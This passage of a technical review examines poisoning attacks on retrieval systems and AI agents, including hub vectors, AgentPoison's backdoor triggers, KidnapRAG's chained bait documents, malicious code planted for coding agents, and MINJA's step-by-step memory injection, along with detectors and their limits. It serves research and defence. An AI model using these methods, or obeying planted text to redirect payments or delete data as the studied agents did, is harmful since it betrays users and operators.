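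Texts built this way are usually gibberish, but newer methods relax some earlier limits. *TROPT* (2026) appends an optimised string to a readable malicious passage, and one version works on an OpenAI embedding model available to outsiders only through its API. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) trains a model to generate texts with a chosen embedding. These texts are still nonsensical, but they resemble ordinary writing closely enough to be hard to detect by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model.

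Public datasets that include their embeddings remove the obstacle altogether. Developers download them from platforms such as Hugging Face and load the texts and vectors together, so nobody checks that each vector matches its text. Li and colleagues poisoned three such datasets without running an embedding model. Their experiment tested what happens after a developer loads the poisoned copy, but not how likely anyone is to choose it over the original.

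The remedy is to recompute every embedding from the text. Li and colleagues consider this too expensive to do often, but they estimate that it would cost about $166 for a corpus of 138 million documents with OpenAI's cheaper embedding model. That seems affordable for a dataset that a company loads once. A spot check would cost almost nothing. If 1% of entries are poisoned, a random sample of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one planted vector, and embedding its text again with the same model would produce a different vector. Neither measure helps against poisoned text submitted to the corpus, because its embedding is genuine.

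### Correcting for hubs

Researchers were trying to reduce natural hubness before anyone used it for attacks, and some of their methods can also be used against planted vectors. The most direct method subtracts the mean from every vector and rescales the results to unit length, which removes the shared component $m$. In Li and colleagues' tests, this cut planted vectors' share of the top ten results to between 2% and 12%, but left recall, the share of the right results that a search returns, at only 59% to 77%. Another method kept recall at 86% or more, but planted vectors still took at least 65% of the top ten places.

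Querybank normalisation, which Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested, keeps a bank of typical queries and lowers the scores of items that rank near the top for them. It stopped their general-purpose hub from ranking first for any caption, and it slightly improved ordinary searches. Hubs aimed at one cluster of captions still ranked first for 95% of those captions, because the bank held too few similar queries. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the system has to redo the calculations whenever the collection changes. A faster version left the general-purpose hub in the top ten for 45% of queries, compared with 12% for the full version.

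### Scanning for hubs

Habler and colleagues' Adversarial Hubness Detector scans a vector store for hubs without changing how search works. It runs thousands of sample queries and counts how often each item comes back, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches. It then measures how far each count lies from the median. It also checks whether an item attracts queries from many unrelated clusters, and whether it still does after small random changes to the queries.

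In two image collections of about 5,000 items, each with ten planted hubs, the ten items the scanner ranked most suspicious included nine of the hubs. The top twenty included all ten hubs and ten false alarms. The scanner did worse on hubs aimed at a single topic. Habler and colleagues planted ten of these alongside 15 harmless general hubs, and a scan of the whole store, limited to ten alerts, found none of the ten because the general hubs filled the list. When they restricted the scan to queries on the targeted topic, it found all ten. An operator therefore has to scan topic by topic or guess which topic an attacker will target. Habler and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the scanner, and they acknowledge that its accuracy depends on sample queries that resemble real ones.

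The success of Li and colleagues' own detector depends on which data the attacker clustered. The detector samples stored documents, uses them as queries and removes any vector that comes back unusually often. On HotpotQA, it cut the planted share from 77% to 7% when the attacker had clustered the stored vectors, but only from 93% to 92% when the attacker had clustered public questions. In the second case, the planted vectors lay among the questions, where a search that starts from documents seldom finds them.

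### Checking documents before they enter

A periodic scan leaves a new hub in place until the next scan. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma move the check to admission, before anyone can retrieve the document. Their gate keeps 5,571 sentinel queries, which stand in for what users might ask. For each new document $d$ it computes

$$h(d) = \frac{\text{number of sentinels whose top ten } d \text{ would enter}}{\text{number of sentinels}}.$$

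The threshold was 0.0007, so the gate set a document aside for review if it would enter the top ten for about four sentinels. The gate stopped every general-purpose hub that the researchers planted as a vector and, on average, 91% of hubs made from text. It also set aside about 1% of ordinary documents and 86% of natural hubs, which are legitimate documents that are retrieved for many queries. The gate added about 3% to the time it took to store each document.

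*Coverage Is Not Containment*, by the same two researchers, describes a way past this gate. The attacker submits ten documents whose vectors surround that of a single target query, instead of one document that many queries retrieve. Each would enter the top ten for very few sentinels, so the gate admits nearly all of them, and together they fill the target's top ten. The attack also works with fluent passages, and when these combined the query's wording with a false claim, a small language model repeated the claim for 88% of targets.

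A gate that compares new documents with one another can detect ten near-duplicates. When Pathak and Sharma added two such checks, the attacker spread the documents further apart and still held an average of 4.5 of the ten places on their first corpus and 7.8 on a second.

They then argue that no better check of this type can exist. Let $A$ be the distribution of batches that an attacker submits and $B$ the distribution of legitimate batches on a single topic. For any test that sees only the embeddings in a batch and the sentinels,

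$$\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate} \le \mathrm{TV}(A, B).$$

Recall is the share of attacks that the test flags. $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. The inequality follows because "the test flags this batch" is one such event. If an attacker can make batches that look just like legitimate ones, the distance is close to zero, and any test that catches most attacks must also reject most legitimate uploads.

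The proof assumes that the test has no information about the documents' wording, who submitted them or which queries will later retrieve them. It also assumes that attack and legitimate batches contain the same number of documents. The attacker in the experiments knows the embedding model, the gate and its sentinels, and an attacker who knew less might not find positions that pass. The paper's abstract extends the result to every filter at ingestion, which is more than the proposition supports. For example, the proposition doesn't cover a check that compared the text of the ten documents and detected that they all made the same surprising claim. The experiments included one check on the text itself, a perplexity filter, which flagged none of the fluent passages.

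The inequality also limits detection only if the distance is close to zero, which has to be tested empirically. Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on every signal they could compute from the batches. It separated attacks perfectly from naturally occurring topics, including niche ones that the sentinels covered poorly. It did no better than chance only against legitimate batches that they had moved to the same kind of location as the attacks. When such batches were included, it caught 4.2% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. How much the inequality limits detection in practice therefore depends on how often real users upload material in such locations, which they didn't measure. The classifier's failure also doesn't prove that the two distributions are the same, since a better classifier might tell them apart.

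The limit doesn't apply to checks on who submitted a document, or to monitoring after documents are admitted. Pathak and Sharma built a monitor that flags a group of recently added documents if one query retrieves them and hardly any others do. A range of queries tends to retrieve genuine new material on a topic. The monitor caught all 300 test attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, but they didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could add the documents slowly, so that they no longer count as recent, or submit queries to make them look popular.

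## How does a poisoned document become an agent's action?

PoisonedRAG changes an answer that a person reads. When an agent retrieves a planted text, the text can also change a tool call. The table shows four of the ways this can happen, using the example of an attacker who wants the accounts agent to send a payment to his own account.

| What the planted text supplies | What the accounts agent retrieves | What it does next |
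|---|---|---|
| A false fact | A supplier rule containing the attacker's bank details | Calls the payment tool as usual, with the wrong account number as an argument |
| An example to imitate | A record of an earlier invoice that a clerk supposedly paid without checking the account | Skips the check on the new invoice as well |
| An instruction | A price list with a hidden command to pay a different account | Follows the command in the document |
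| A new search | A notice that the supplier's rules are now filed under another name | Searches for that name, which appears only in the attacker's documents |

In the last row, the agent hasn't yet done anything harmful, but the attacker controls what it reads next. An agent may also save what it reads to memory, where later sessions can retrieve it, as *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes.

### False facts

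In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) planted false facts in a knowledge graph, a database that stores things as nodes and the relations between them as edges. The graph described a large body of production code in about 42 million nodes, and agents queried it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. The attack requires write access to the graph, which any logged-in user had because the tool connected through a shared database session without per-user permissions. The agents used structured queries instead of similarity search, so the planted nodes didn't have to outrank other results.

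In the main scenario, the attacker adds three nodes: a function that handles user requests, one that cleans the input, and one that passes it to a database. The cleaning function doesn't exist in the real code. Before the poisoning, an agent reported it couldn't confirm that anything cleaned the input. Afterwards, it concluded that the risk of SQL injection appeared to be mitigated.

The researchers gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a tool that returned this data, then asked each model 30 times whether the risk was mitigated. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in the other 269. Six of those acceptances, all from Claude Sonnet 4.6, came with caveats. Not counting them as acceptances lowers that model's acceptance rate to 80%.

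In another scenario, closer to an action, the attacker adds an entry for a newer version of a software package, with a link to his own site. All nine models trusted the entry in every trial. A coding agent told to install the latest version could pass that link to its install command. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues measured only the models' stated conclusions, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

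The near-perfect success rate also depends on the question and the quality of the forgery. When the researchers asked three models for a general analysis of the function's security, trust fell to 3%, 7% and 55%. Planted nodes with suspicious names fooled none of those models, while nodes with plausible names but other warning signs, such as the wrong file extension, fooled them 15% to 32% of the time. The models also usually rejected planted code examples that were obviously insecure. The accounts agent is more vulnerable on both counts, because it asks a narrow question about which account to pay and a forged account number looks no more dangerous than a real one.

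Whether a model accepts a false claim can also depend on how the data reaches it. GPT-5.1 never accepted the claim when the researchers pasted the data into its prompt as text, but always accepted it when the same data came from a tool. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it almost every time either way. Testing a model with pasted documents can therefore miss a weakness that appears only when the model works as an agent.

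### Examples to imitate

Many agents keep a store of past tasks and retrieve the most similar ones as examples before acting. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, showed how to plant a backdoor in such a store without changing the model. Write the store as pairs $(k_i, v_i)$, where the key $k_i$ is a past query and the value $v_i$ records how the agent handled it. Given a new query $q$, the agent retrieves the $K$ pairs with the most similar keys, $\mathcal{E}_K(q, \mathcal{D})$, and chooses the action

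$$a = \mathrm{LLM}\big(q, \mathcal{E}_K(q, \mathcal{D})\big).$$

The attacker chooses a trigger, a string of a few tokens, and plants a handful of key-value pairs in the agent's store. Each planted key is an ordinary query with the trigger inserted, and each planted value shows the action the attacker wants. Queries containing the trigger should retrieve the planted pairs, while other queries should retrieve genuine ones. The attacker needs write access to the store, a copy of the embedding model and a way to get the trigger into a query. For example, a supplier could print the trigger on an invoice.

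An arbitrary string might leave the query's embedding close to genuine cases, so the attacker has to search for one that works. The Black-Hole Attack places vectors where queries already fall. AgentPoison instead finds a trigger that moves queries into an otherwise empty region, where the planted keys are. It solves

$$\min_x \; L_{\text{uni}}(x) + \lambda L_{\text{cpt}}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{tar}}(x) \le \eta_{\text{tar}}, \;\; L_{\text{coh}}(x) \le \eta_{\text{coh}}.$$

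The two terms being minimised are distances in the embedding space. For a sample $Q$ of ordinary queries, an embedding model $E$ and the centres $c_1, \dots, c_N$ of the clusters formed by genuine keys,

$$L_{\text{uni}}(x) = -\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q \in Q} \|E(q \oplus x) - c_n\|, \qquad L_{\text{cpt}}(x) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \|E(q \oplus x) - \bar{E}(x)\|,$$

where $q \oplus x$ is the query with the trigger inserted and $\bar{E}(x)$ is the average embedding of the sample queries with the trigger. The uniqueness loss $L_{\text{uni}}$ falls as triggered queries move away from genuine keys. The compactness loss $L_{\text{cpt}}$ falls as they move closer together, which also brings them closer to the planted keys, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

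The constraints concern what happens after retrieval and how the trigger looks. The target loss $L_{\text{tar}}$ requires the model to be sufficiently likely to choose the attacker's action once it sees the planted examples. The coherence loss $L_{\text{coh}}$ requires the triggered query to remain reasonably probable under a small language model, so that a filter for gibberish doesn't catch it. The program starts with triggers suggested by a language model. It then uses gradients to find promising token swaps, discards those that break the constraints and keeps the best few for the next round. (In early rounds it also accepts a trigger that merely improves the target loss.)

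Chen and colleagues tested three agents. Agent-Driver plans a car's movements, EHRAgent writes code to query patient records, and the third answers questions using ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with actions such as searches.

| Agent | Store | Planted examples | Target action | What counted as a real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | 23,000 driving cases | 20 (0.09%) | Stop suddenly | The planned path strays too far from the correct one within three seconds |
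| ReAct | 10,000 Wikipedia passages | 4 (0.04%) | Reason from the presence of the trigger | A wrong or unhelpful answer |
| EHRAgent | 700 past queries | 2 (0.29%) | Delete a patient's data | A deletion command in the agent's code |

The paper gives the poison rate as below 0.1%, but two examples in 700 is nearly three times that.

To poison the driving agent, the attacker took genuine cases in which stopping was correct and added the trigger, so that the model would associate the trigger with stopping. Checking whether each recorded action was right would not reveal the poisoning.

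The next table averages the results over two retriever types. Retrieval succeeds only if every retrieved example is a planted one. The action rate covers only cases where retrieval succeeded, while the effect rate covers all test cases.

| Agent | Model | Retrieval | Target action, given retrieval | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | GPT-3.5 | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| Agent-Driver | Llama 3 | 80% | 94% | 57% |
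| ReAct | GPT-3.5 | 65% | 64% | 65% |
| ReAct | Llama 3 | 63% | 22% | 72% |
| EHRAgent | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 95% | 56% |
| EHRAgent | Llama 3 | 98% | 15% | 67% |

Across all the tests, the average attack success rate was 81% for retrieval, 59% for the chosen action and 63% for the real effect. The abstract reports an average above 80%, which matches only the retrieval figure. Without the trigger, the attacked agents' accuracy was on average less than one percentage point below that of unattacked agents.

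EHRAgent with GPT-3.5 chose deletion in about 93% of all cases, but only 56% ended with a deletion command, so many of the attacks failed later in the pipeline.

The Llama 3 results are harder to explain. EHRAgent chose deletion in only about 14% of cases, yet Chen and colleagues counted a real effect in 67%. Under an older attack called BadChain, with one of the retrievers, the agent retrieved the planted examples in only 31% of cases, yet the real-effect rate was 66%. Something other than the planted examples must have contributed to these scores. The question-answering agent's scores have a similar problem. Any wrong or unhelpful answer counted as an effect, and the Llama 3 version got only about half of the questions right without an attack. The paper gives no effect rate for unattacked agents, so readers can't subtract these ordinary errors.

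GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 are also several generations old. AgentPoison forced refusals in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, which suggests that the retrieval method still works. *Oracle Poisoning* shows that much newer models accept false facts from their tools. Neither finding shows how often a current agent would copy a harmful action from a planted example.

### Instructions and redirected searches

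A planted instruction has to compete with the user's request, which is still in the agent's context. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared direct instructions with a less direct attack on agents that search a corpus several times before answering. The experiments used two agent frameworks, ReAct and WebThinker, the latter designed for reasoning models. The attacker always wanted the agent to give the same harmful answer, whatever the question.

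The direct version told the agent to ignore its task and give that answer. This often failed because the model returned to the user's question in its next step and carried on searching.

KidnapRAG changes the question the agent is trying to answer. The attacker can't see the corpus, the retriever or the model, and can only publish documents that the system may index. He begins by asking the system the target question himself and noting the search queries it displays. He then writes three kinds of document:

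1. A bait document opens with one of the expected queries, as in PoisonedRAG. It claims that a term in the question is invalid or means something else, and recommends a new search.
2. A link document turns up in that new search. It assures the agent that it's on the right track and recommends another search, which may lead to a further link.
3. The final document supplies the attacker's answer.

The recommended searches contain an invented name that appears only in the attacker's documents within the corpus. No genuine documents therefore compete with the planted ones, whereas they can with PoisonedRAG. The attacker can also reuse the same links and final document for every question.

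The table gives the range of success rates over three datasets whose questions require combining several facts.

| Agent and model | Direct instruction | PoisonedRAG | KidnapRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 17–18% | 2–10% | 39–66% |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 16–21% | 0–8% | 62–78% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 0–4% | 2–5% | 46–57% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0–1% | 2–9% | 23–53% |

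An attack that combined several kinds of injected instruction did better against Qwen, with a success rate of up to 46%, but never exceeded 4% against the other models. Direct instructions worked less often on WebThinker, but the two frameworks also used different models, so the difference could come from the framework or the model.

The attack depended on the sequence of documents. With QwQ on the HotpotQA dataset, the full attack succeeded 51% of the time. Removing the links cut this to 19%, and putting all the content into one document cut it to 6%. A longer chain wasn't always better. The HotpotQA results in the table use the length that worked best for each model, so an attacker who had to guess the length would do somewhat worse.

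The attacker doesn't have to see the agent's searches. When Choi and colleagues hid the intermediate steps from the attacker, the KidnapRAG attack still succeeded against WebThinker in 23% to 38% of cases.

All of these rates are for final answers, because the agents had no tools that could do damage. The documents are also easier to notice than a forged supplier rule would be, because much of their text imitates system messages.

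### Does searching again protect the agent?

An agent that searches several times has more opportunities to discover that a document is false. PoisonedRAG's weak results against ReAct and WebThinker seem to support this, as does its lower success rate in Zou and colleagues' test of a model that ran its own searches. But PoisonedRAG was designed to support a plausible wrong answer, and Choi and colleagues used it to produce a fixed harmful one. Their result shows that agents often reject text that doesn't fit the question, and is weaker evidence about how they handle plausible false text. Even the failed attacks interfered with the task. Qwen's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 68% to 44% when PoisonedRAG's documents were in the corpus.

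Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tested plausible wrong answers on search agents built with gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from OpenAI. The questions came from BrowseComp, a difficult benchmark in which the agent must find something that meets several conditions. To get believable wrong answers, the researchers collected mistakes other models had made on the same questions. They then had a model write a document supporting each wrong answer. This produced 641 questions, each with a false answer and a matching document.

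In one experiment, researchers inserted the planted document directly into the agents' search results, anywhere from the first search to the fifth. The agents gave the attacker's exact answer about 80% of the time, and the timing made little difference. After seeing the document, they searched less and reported greater confidence. They often tried to verify the claim, found no support for it and gave the false answer anyway. The larger model recovered slightly when the document appeared in the fourth or fifth search, but its accuracy stayed well below what it achieved without poisoning.

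The attack was less successful when the agent had to find the document itself. With one planted document per question in a corpus of more than 100,000 clean ones, the 120B agent gave the attacker's answer 22.9% of the time. Its accuracy fell by only 12.9 points, from 21.9% to 9.0%, so many of the successes were probably on questions it would have got wrong anyway. Salesforce also simulated an attacker who knows the topic but not the exact question, by splitting each question into three facts and planting a document for each. This attack worked 18.5% of the time.

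If agents in the larger corpus were fooled as readily as those in the first experiment, they must have found the planted document on fewer than three questions in ten. Searching more often increases that risk. If each search has an independent probability $p$ of returning a planted document, an agent that runs $n$ searches encounters at least one with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each search has a 10% chance of retrieving a planted document, five independent searches have a 41% chance of retrieving at least one. Real searches aren't independent, because a planted document can influence the next query, as in KidnapRAG.

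An additional experiment in *Oracle Poisoning* provides the best evidence that cross-checking can work. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave three models a second tool that searched the source code itself and reported that the invented cleaning function wasn't there. Trust in the false claim fell from 100% to zero for two models and to 25% for the third. Most answers either pointed out the contradiction or rejected the graph's claim. However, each model had only ten trials, and the second tool gave an unusually clear answer.

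Weaker evidence didn't have the same effect. In a follow-up test, an agent looked for work records that mentioned the cleaning function and found none, but it kept its conclusion, explaining that not all code changes appear in such records. The search agents behaved similarly when they couldn't find support for a false answer.

A source seems to help when it directly contradicts the planted claim and the attacker can't write to it. A second search of the same corpus may meet neither condition. If the accounts agent looks up the supplier's bank details again, it may retrieve four more documents from the same attacker. Comparing the account number with the one on the company's last ten bank transfers would be a better check, because an attacker who can upload documents can't alter the bank's records.

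### Code that the agent runs

A poisoned code repository can cause harm without the agent accepting a false claim or obeying an instruction. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) hid malicious code where a coding agent would run it during an ordinary task, for example while running the project's tests. They assume the attacker can edit the repository before the agent works on it. The attacker can also test the changes on the same kind of agent and read its record of what it did and why.

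Their program automates the attack in three stages:

1. It gives the agent the task on a clean copy of the repository and works out which parts of the code run along the way.
2. It tells a model that the repository contains malicious code and asks it to rank those parts by how suspicious they look. The program then chooses from the bottom of the list.
3. It plants the malicious code in four different disguises and tests each one on the agent. If the agent catches them all, the program uses its stated reasons to design four more, for up to three rounds. Successful disguises go into a library for use on other repositories.

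The researchers used 136 repositories in nine programming languages, assigning 34 to each of four coding agents. They tried to steal data, delete files, replace trusted settings with the attacker's own, or create hidden access to the software. Automated checks confirmed the effects, for instance by searching the attacker's mailbox for passwords planted in the repository. An attack counted only if the agent failed to detect it.

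| Agent and model | Steal data | Delete files | Change settings | Create hidden access | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek, V4-Flash | 76% | 44% | 85% | 94% | 75.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Luna | 45% | 85% | 65% | 97% | 73.1% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 41% | 44% | 74% | 100% | 64.7% |
| OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 | 61% | 45% | 94% | 91% | 73.8% |
| All | 56% | 55% | 79% | 96% | 71.6% |

The tests used current commercial agents and measured effects on files and data rather than the model's statements. But each percentage is the share of repositories where at least one of up to twelve disguises worked. On average, the program ran about seven tests per repository and type of attack. When Yang and colleagues allowed only one attempt at a random location, data theft from the Deepseek agent succeeded 3% of the time and file deletion never did. An attacker who can't test disguises on the agent first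 would therefore do much worse, unless he could reuse one that had worked elsewhere.

The researchers tested how well the disguises carried over by replaying the 384 successful attacks on other combinations of agent and model, covering 12 models. Changing only the model moved the average success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing only the surrounding software moved it by at most 9. Opus 4.8 was the most resistant of the four main models, with attacks succeeding 28% to 29% of the time in every agent, while the rates for V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 stayed above 49%. All of these attacks had already succeeded against at least one agent, so the rates don't estimate the danger from a typical poisoned repository.

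Newer or larger models were not always safer. 28% of the replayed attacks succeeded against GLM-5.3, compared with 56% against GLM-5.2, but DeepSeek's V4-Pro did no better than the smaller V4-Flash.

The agents could have opened any file in these repositories, but they ran some of the code without reading it. In one successful attack, the malicious code was deep inside a long chain of nearly identical functions, and the agent ran the whole chain without inspecting the intermediate steps. In another, the attacker put the code in a security folder and added a false audit log to suggest that someone had already reviewed it.

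## What happens when an agent stores the poison in its own memory?

A planted document or doctored repository can affect an agent only while the agent still comes across it. An agent with memory may save its own copy, which remains after someone deletes the original. The copy may also omit the source, so a stranger's claim looks like something the agent learned from its own work.

### The memory cycle

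Agent memory works in a cycle of retrieving, acting and writing. *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark from Microsoft and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, describes the cycle with two functions. Let $x_t$ be the user's request in session $t$, $\tau_t$ the record of what the agent read and did, and $M_t$ the contents of memory afterwards. Then

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t).$$

At the start of a session, the retrieval function $\rho$ picks the stored items $c_t$ that enter the context. At the end, the write function $U$ updates the memory. If an attacker gets text into one tool result, that text becomes part of the session record $\tau_t$. $U$ can then write it into $M_t$, and $\rho$ can bring it into the context of a later session. If the text changes what the agent does in that later session, the session's record carries the effect back into memory.

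In many memory systems, a language model summarises a session, extracts facts from it or revises older notes, rather than saving it word for word. A sentence from a stranger's email can then turn into a statement about what the user wants. In the benchmark's example, an email falsely claims that the user likes outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent with memory might save the claim as a preference and leak every invoice from then on, while an agent without memory might leak only one.

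Suppose that someone uploads a price list to the accounts agent's purchasing portal, with a line about a supplier's new bank account.

| Session | What the agent retrieves from memory | What it does | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about this supplier | Reads the price list to answer a clerk's question about prices | A note of the new account, without its source |
| 2 | Notes on another supplier | Pays that supplier correctly | An ordinary note |
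| 3 | The note from session 1 | Pays the attacker | A record of a successful payment to the new account |
| 4 | The note and the payment record | Pays the attacker again | A procedure for this supplier's invoices, with the new account in it |
| 5 | The procedure, after a clerk has deleted the price list and the first note | Pays the attacker again | Another payment record |

Nothing goes wrong in the first two sessions. By session 4 the agent has a rule and a precedent that seem to confirm each other. The attack can still fail at any step. The agent might not save the line, might not retrieve the note, or might check the account anyway.

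### What sets off a write

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four channels by which text gets into memory:

1. Someone, or something the agent reads, explicitly tells it to remember a statement.
2. The developer's standing instructions tell the agent to save whatever seems useful, and the model decides that the text qualifies.
3. The context fills up or the session ends, and the agent compacts the history into a summary.
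4. The agent completes a task and turns what it did into a reusable procedure, often called a skill.

They tested the channels on two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. After each attack, they looked for the planted statement in memory. If they found it, they made a related request in a new session and checked whether the response reflected the poison.

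| Planted text | Channel | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: effect once stored | Hermes: stored | Hermes: effect once stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 1 | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command that waits for the user to say something like "yes" | 1 | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Claim repeated many times | 3 | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| False fact | 2 | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
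| False record of a past success | 2 | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Task designed to become a skill | 4 | – | – | 58% | 62% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that an attack succeeds from start to finish. That chance is about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes for a false fact, with the same model in both. Hermes saves to memory more freely and compacts its memory sooner. It also adds a snapshot of its memory to the standing instructions at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves a stored item only if it searches for it.

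The test was simpler than real use because the researchers pasted poisoned content from email, Slack and web pages beside the user's request and labelled it as external data. *Oracle Poisoning* showed that some models treat pasted data and tool results very differently.

Skills may get worse with use. Hermes can revise a skill each time it runs, and Dash and colleagues argue that the agent treats any step that caused no error as validated. Later revisions would then build on any harmful step that ran without error. Their benchmark doesn't measure this because it has only one follow-up session per attack.

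### Poisoning memory by asking questions

An attacker who uses the agent can poison its memory through ordinary queries, without planting a document. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced this attack, called MINJA. It works without the two things AgentPoison requires, write access to the store and a trigger in the victim's query, but the attacker and the victim must share one memory.

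As in the AgentPoison experiments, the agents retrieve past tasks as examples. Each one pairs a query with the agent's reasoning. In the medical version, the attacker wants questions about patient $v$ to return the data of patient $t$. The ideal poisoned record is

$$\big(a_v,\; [\,b_{v,t},\, R_{a_t}]\big),$$

where $a_v$ is an ordinary question about patient $v$, $R_{a_t}$ is the reasoning that answers the same question about patient $t$, and $b_{v,t}$ is a bridging step that connects them by claiming that the first patient's data is now filed under the second. The query looks innocent, so a later question about patient $v$ will retrieve it. The harm is all in the reasoning, and the attacker can't write that part. He has to get the agent to produce it:

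1. He asks an ordinary question about patient $v$ and adds several sentences explaining that the data has moved. The agent goes along with this, reasons its way to patient $t$ and stores the result.
2. He asks again with the last sentence of the explanation removed. The agent retrieves its earlier record as an example, which makes up for the missing sentence, and it reasons the same way.
3. He keeps cutting until only the ordinary question is left. The agent now produces the false bridging step unprompted and stores it beside a query with nothing suspicious in it.

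Dong and colleagues used 10 to 15 such questions for each swap. The table's last column gives the share of later queries about the victim's term for which the agent produced the attacker's reasoning.

| Agent | What the attacker swaps | Poisoned records stored | Later queries affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III hospital data | One patient for another | 96% | 57% |
| EHRAgent, eICU hospital data | One medication for another | 99% | 90% |
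| Shopping agent, GPT-4 | One product for another | 96% | 77% |
| Shopping agent, GPT-4o | One product for another | 99% | 99% |
| Question-answering agent, GPT-4 or GPT-4o | The right multiple-choice option for a wrong one | 100% | 69% |

On average, the attacker got 98.2% of his records stored and affected 76.8% of later queries. The shopping agent stores only tasks that its user judges successful, but an attacker who is the user can judge his own tasks successful.

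The memories in these tests made the attack easier, however. They started empty or with four records, and none of the 50 or so ordinary queries the researchers mixed in concerned the victim's term. Each attack question also goes through the whole series of cuts, so the agent may have ended up with more poisoned records than ordinary ones.

### How much do ordinary records protect?

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a health-record agent whose memory already held six ordinary records. Two were about the victim and four were general health queries.

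| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved per query | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six ordinary records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six ordinary records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six ordinary records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six records seem to have all but stopped the attack, and retrieving more records brought part of it back by letting the poisoned ones in again. (In the last two rows the attacker also made four queries instead of two, but on its own this had made little difference.)

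Sunil and colleagues conclude that a hospital system with millions of records would be much harder to poison. But they tested a weak version of the attack, with one pair of patients and two to four attack queries, whereas Dong and colleagues used fifteen. Even the shortened query in their printed example contains the claim that the data has moved. Their agent also ranks records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another, so any extra sentence lowers a poisoned record's rank. MINJA removes the explanation to avoid this problem.

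Dong and colleagues' own tests partly support the conclusion. As they raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% on MIMIC-III. It fell only from 96% to 89% on eICU, and from 99% to 98% on the shopping agent. They suggest that MIMIC-III differs because its questions are short and similar across patients, so a question about another patient's last stay in intensive care is almost as good a match as a poisoned one about the victim.

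Unrelated documents barely weakened PoisonedRAG, but in a memory full of near-identical requests, records about other people compete with the poisoned ones for retrieval. The accounts agent's notes on several hundred suppliers' invoices would probably resemble MIMIC-III in this respect.

### Planted successes

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack that plants records of supposedly successful tasks in an agent's memory. A planted record might recommend skipping a data check and marking it as passed, with tags that call the method validated and safe. The attack needs no trigger, since the agent can retrieve the record during any similar task.

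The attack targeted DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent in the MetaGPT framework, running GPT-4o. The attacker supplies what looks like documentation. The agent runs code from it, which builds a memory store with 100 ordinary records and 10 poisoned ones. The agent searches this store by keywords and by embeddings and combines the top three results of each search, so a poisoned record only has to rank in the top three of one search. Over 12 test requests, 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved (47.9%) were poisoned, though poisoned records made up only 9% of the store.

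Srivastava and He write that the agent goes on to adopt the unsafe methods, but they measured only retrieval. The attack also requires the agent to run the attacker's code, and an attacker with that access could write to the memory directly and do plenty of other damage.

The false records of success in Dash and colleagues' benchmark are better evidence on both points because they arrived as plain text, the agent itself did the saving, and the researchers checked what happened next. Across the two stages combined, the false records affected the follow-up session in about 4% of attacks on OpenClaw and 26% on Hermes. These rates are well below what the retrieval figure alone might suggest, but they come from different agents and a different model.

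The poison may not be visible in any single record. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) presents EvoBreak, an attack that spreads a harmful goal over several tasks so that the stored experiences cause harm only in combination.

### Storage, retrieval and behaviour

MINJA and MemoryGraft each cover part of the cycle. *MemoryDojo* follows one piece of planted text through all of it, in five memory systems. The benchmark has 155 trajectories, each of which is a series of sessions with a shared memory instead of a single task:

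- 93 stay within one domain (office work, travel, banking or Slack) and run for 3 to 35 sessions.
- 31 mix tasks from all four domains and run for 5 to 60 sessions.
- 31 repeat the mixed tasks after the researchers have loaded about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation into memory.

In the main experiment, the researchers add the poison once, to a tool result in the first session, and then let the agent continue its tasks. The attacker wants the agent to send a certain email or Slack message, recommend a certain hotel, or transfer $10 to a certain account. For every later session, the benchmark records whether the agent retrieved any of the poison and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

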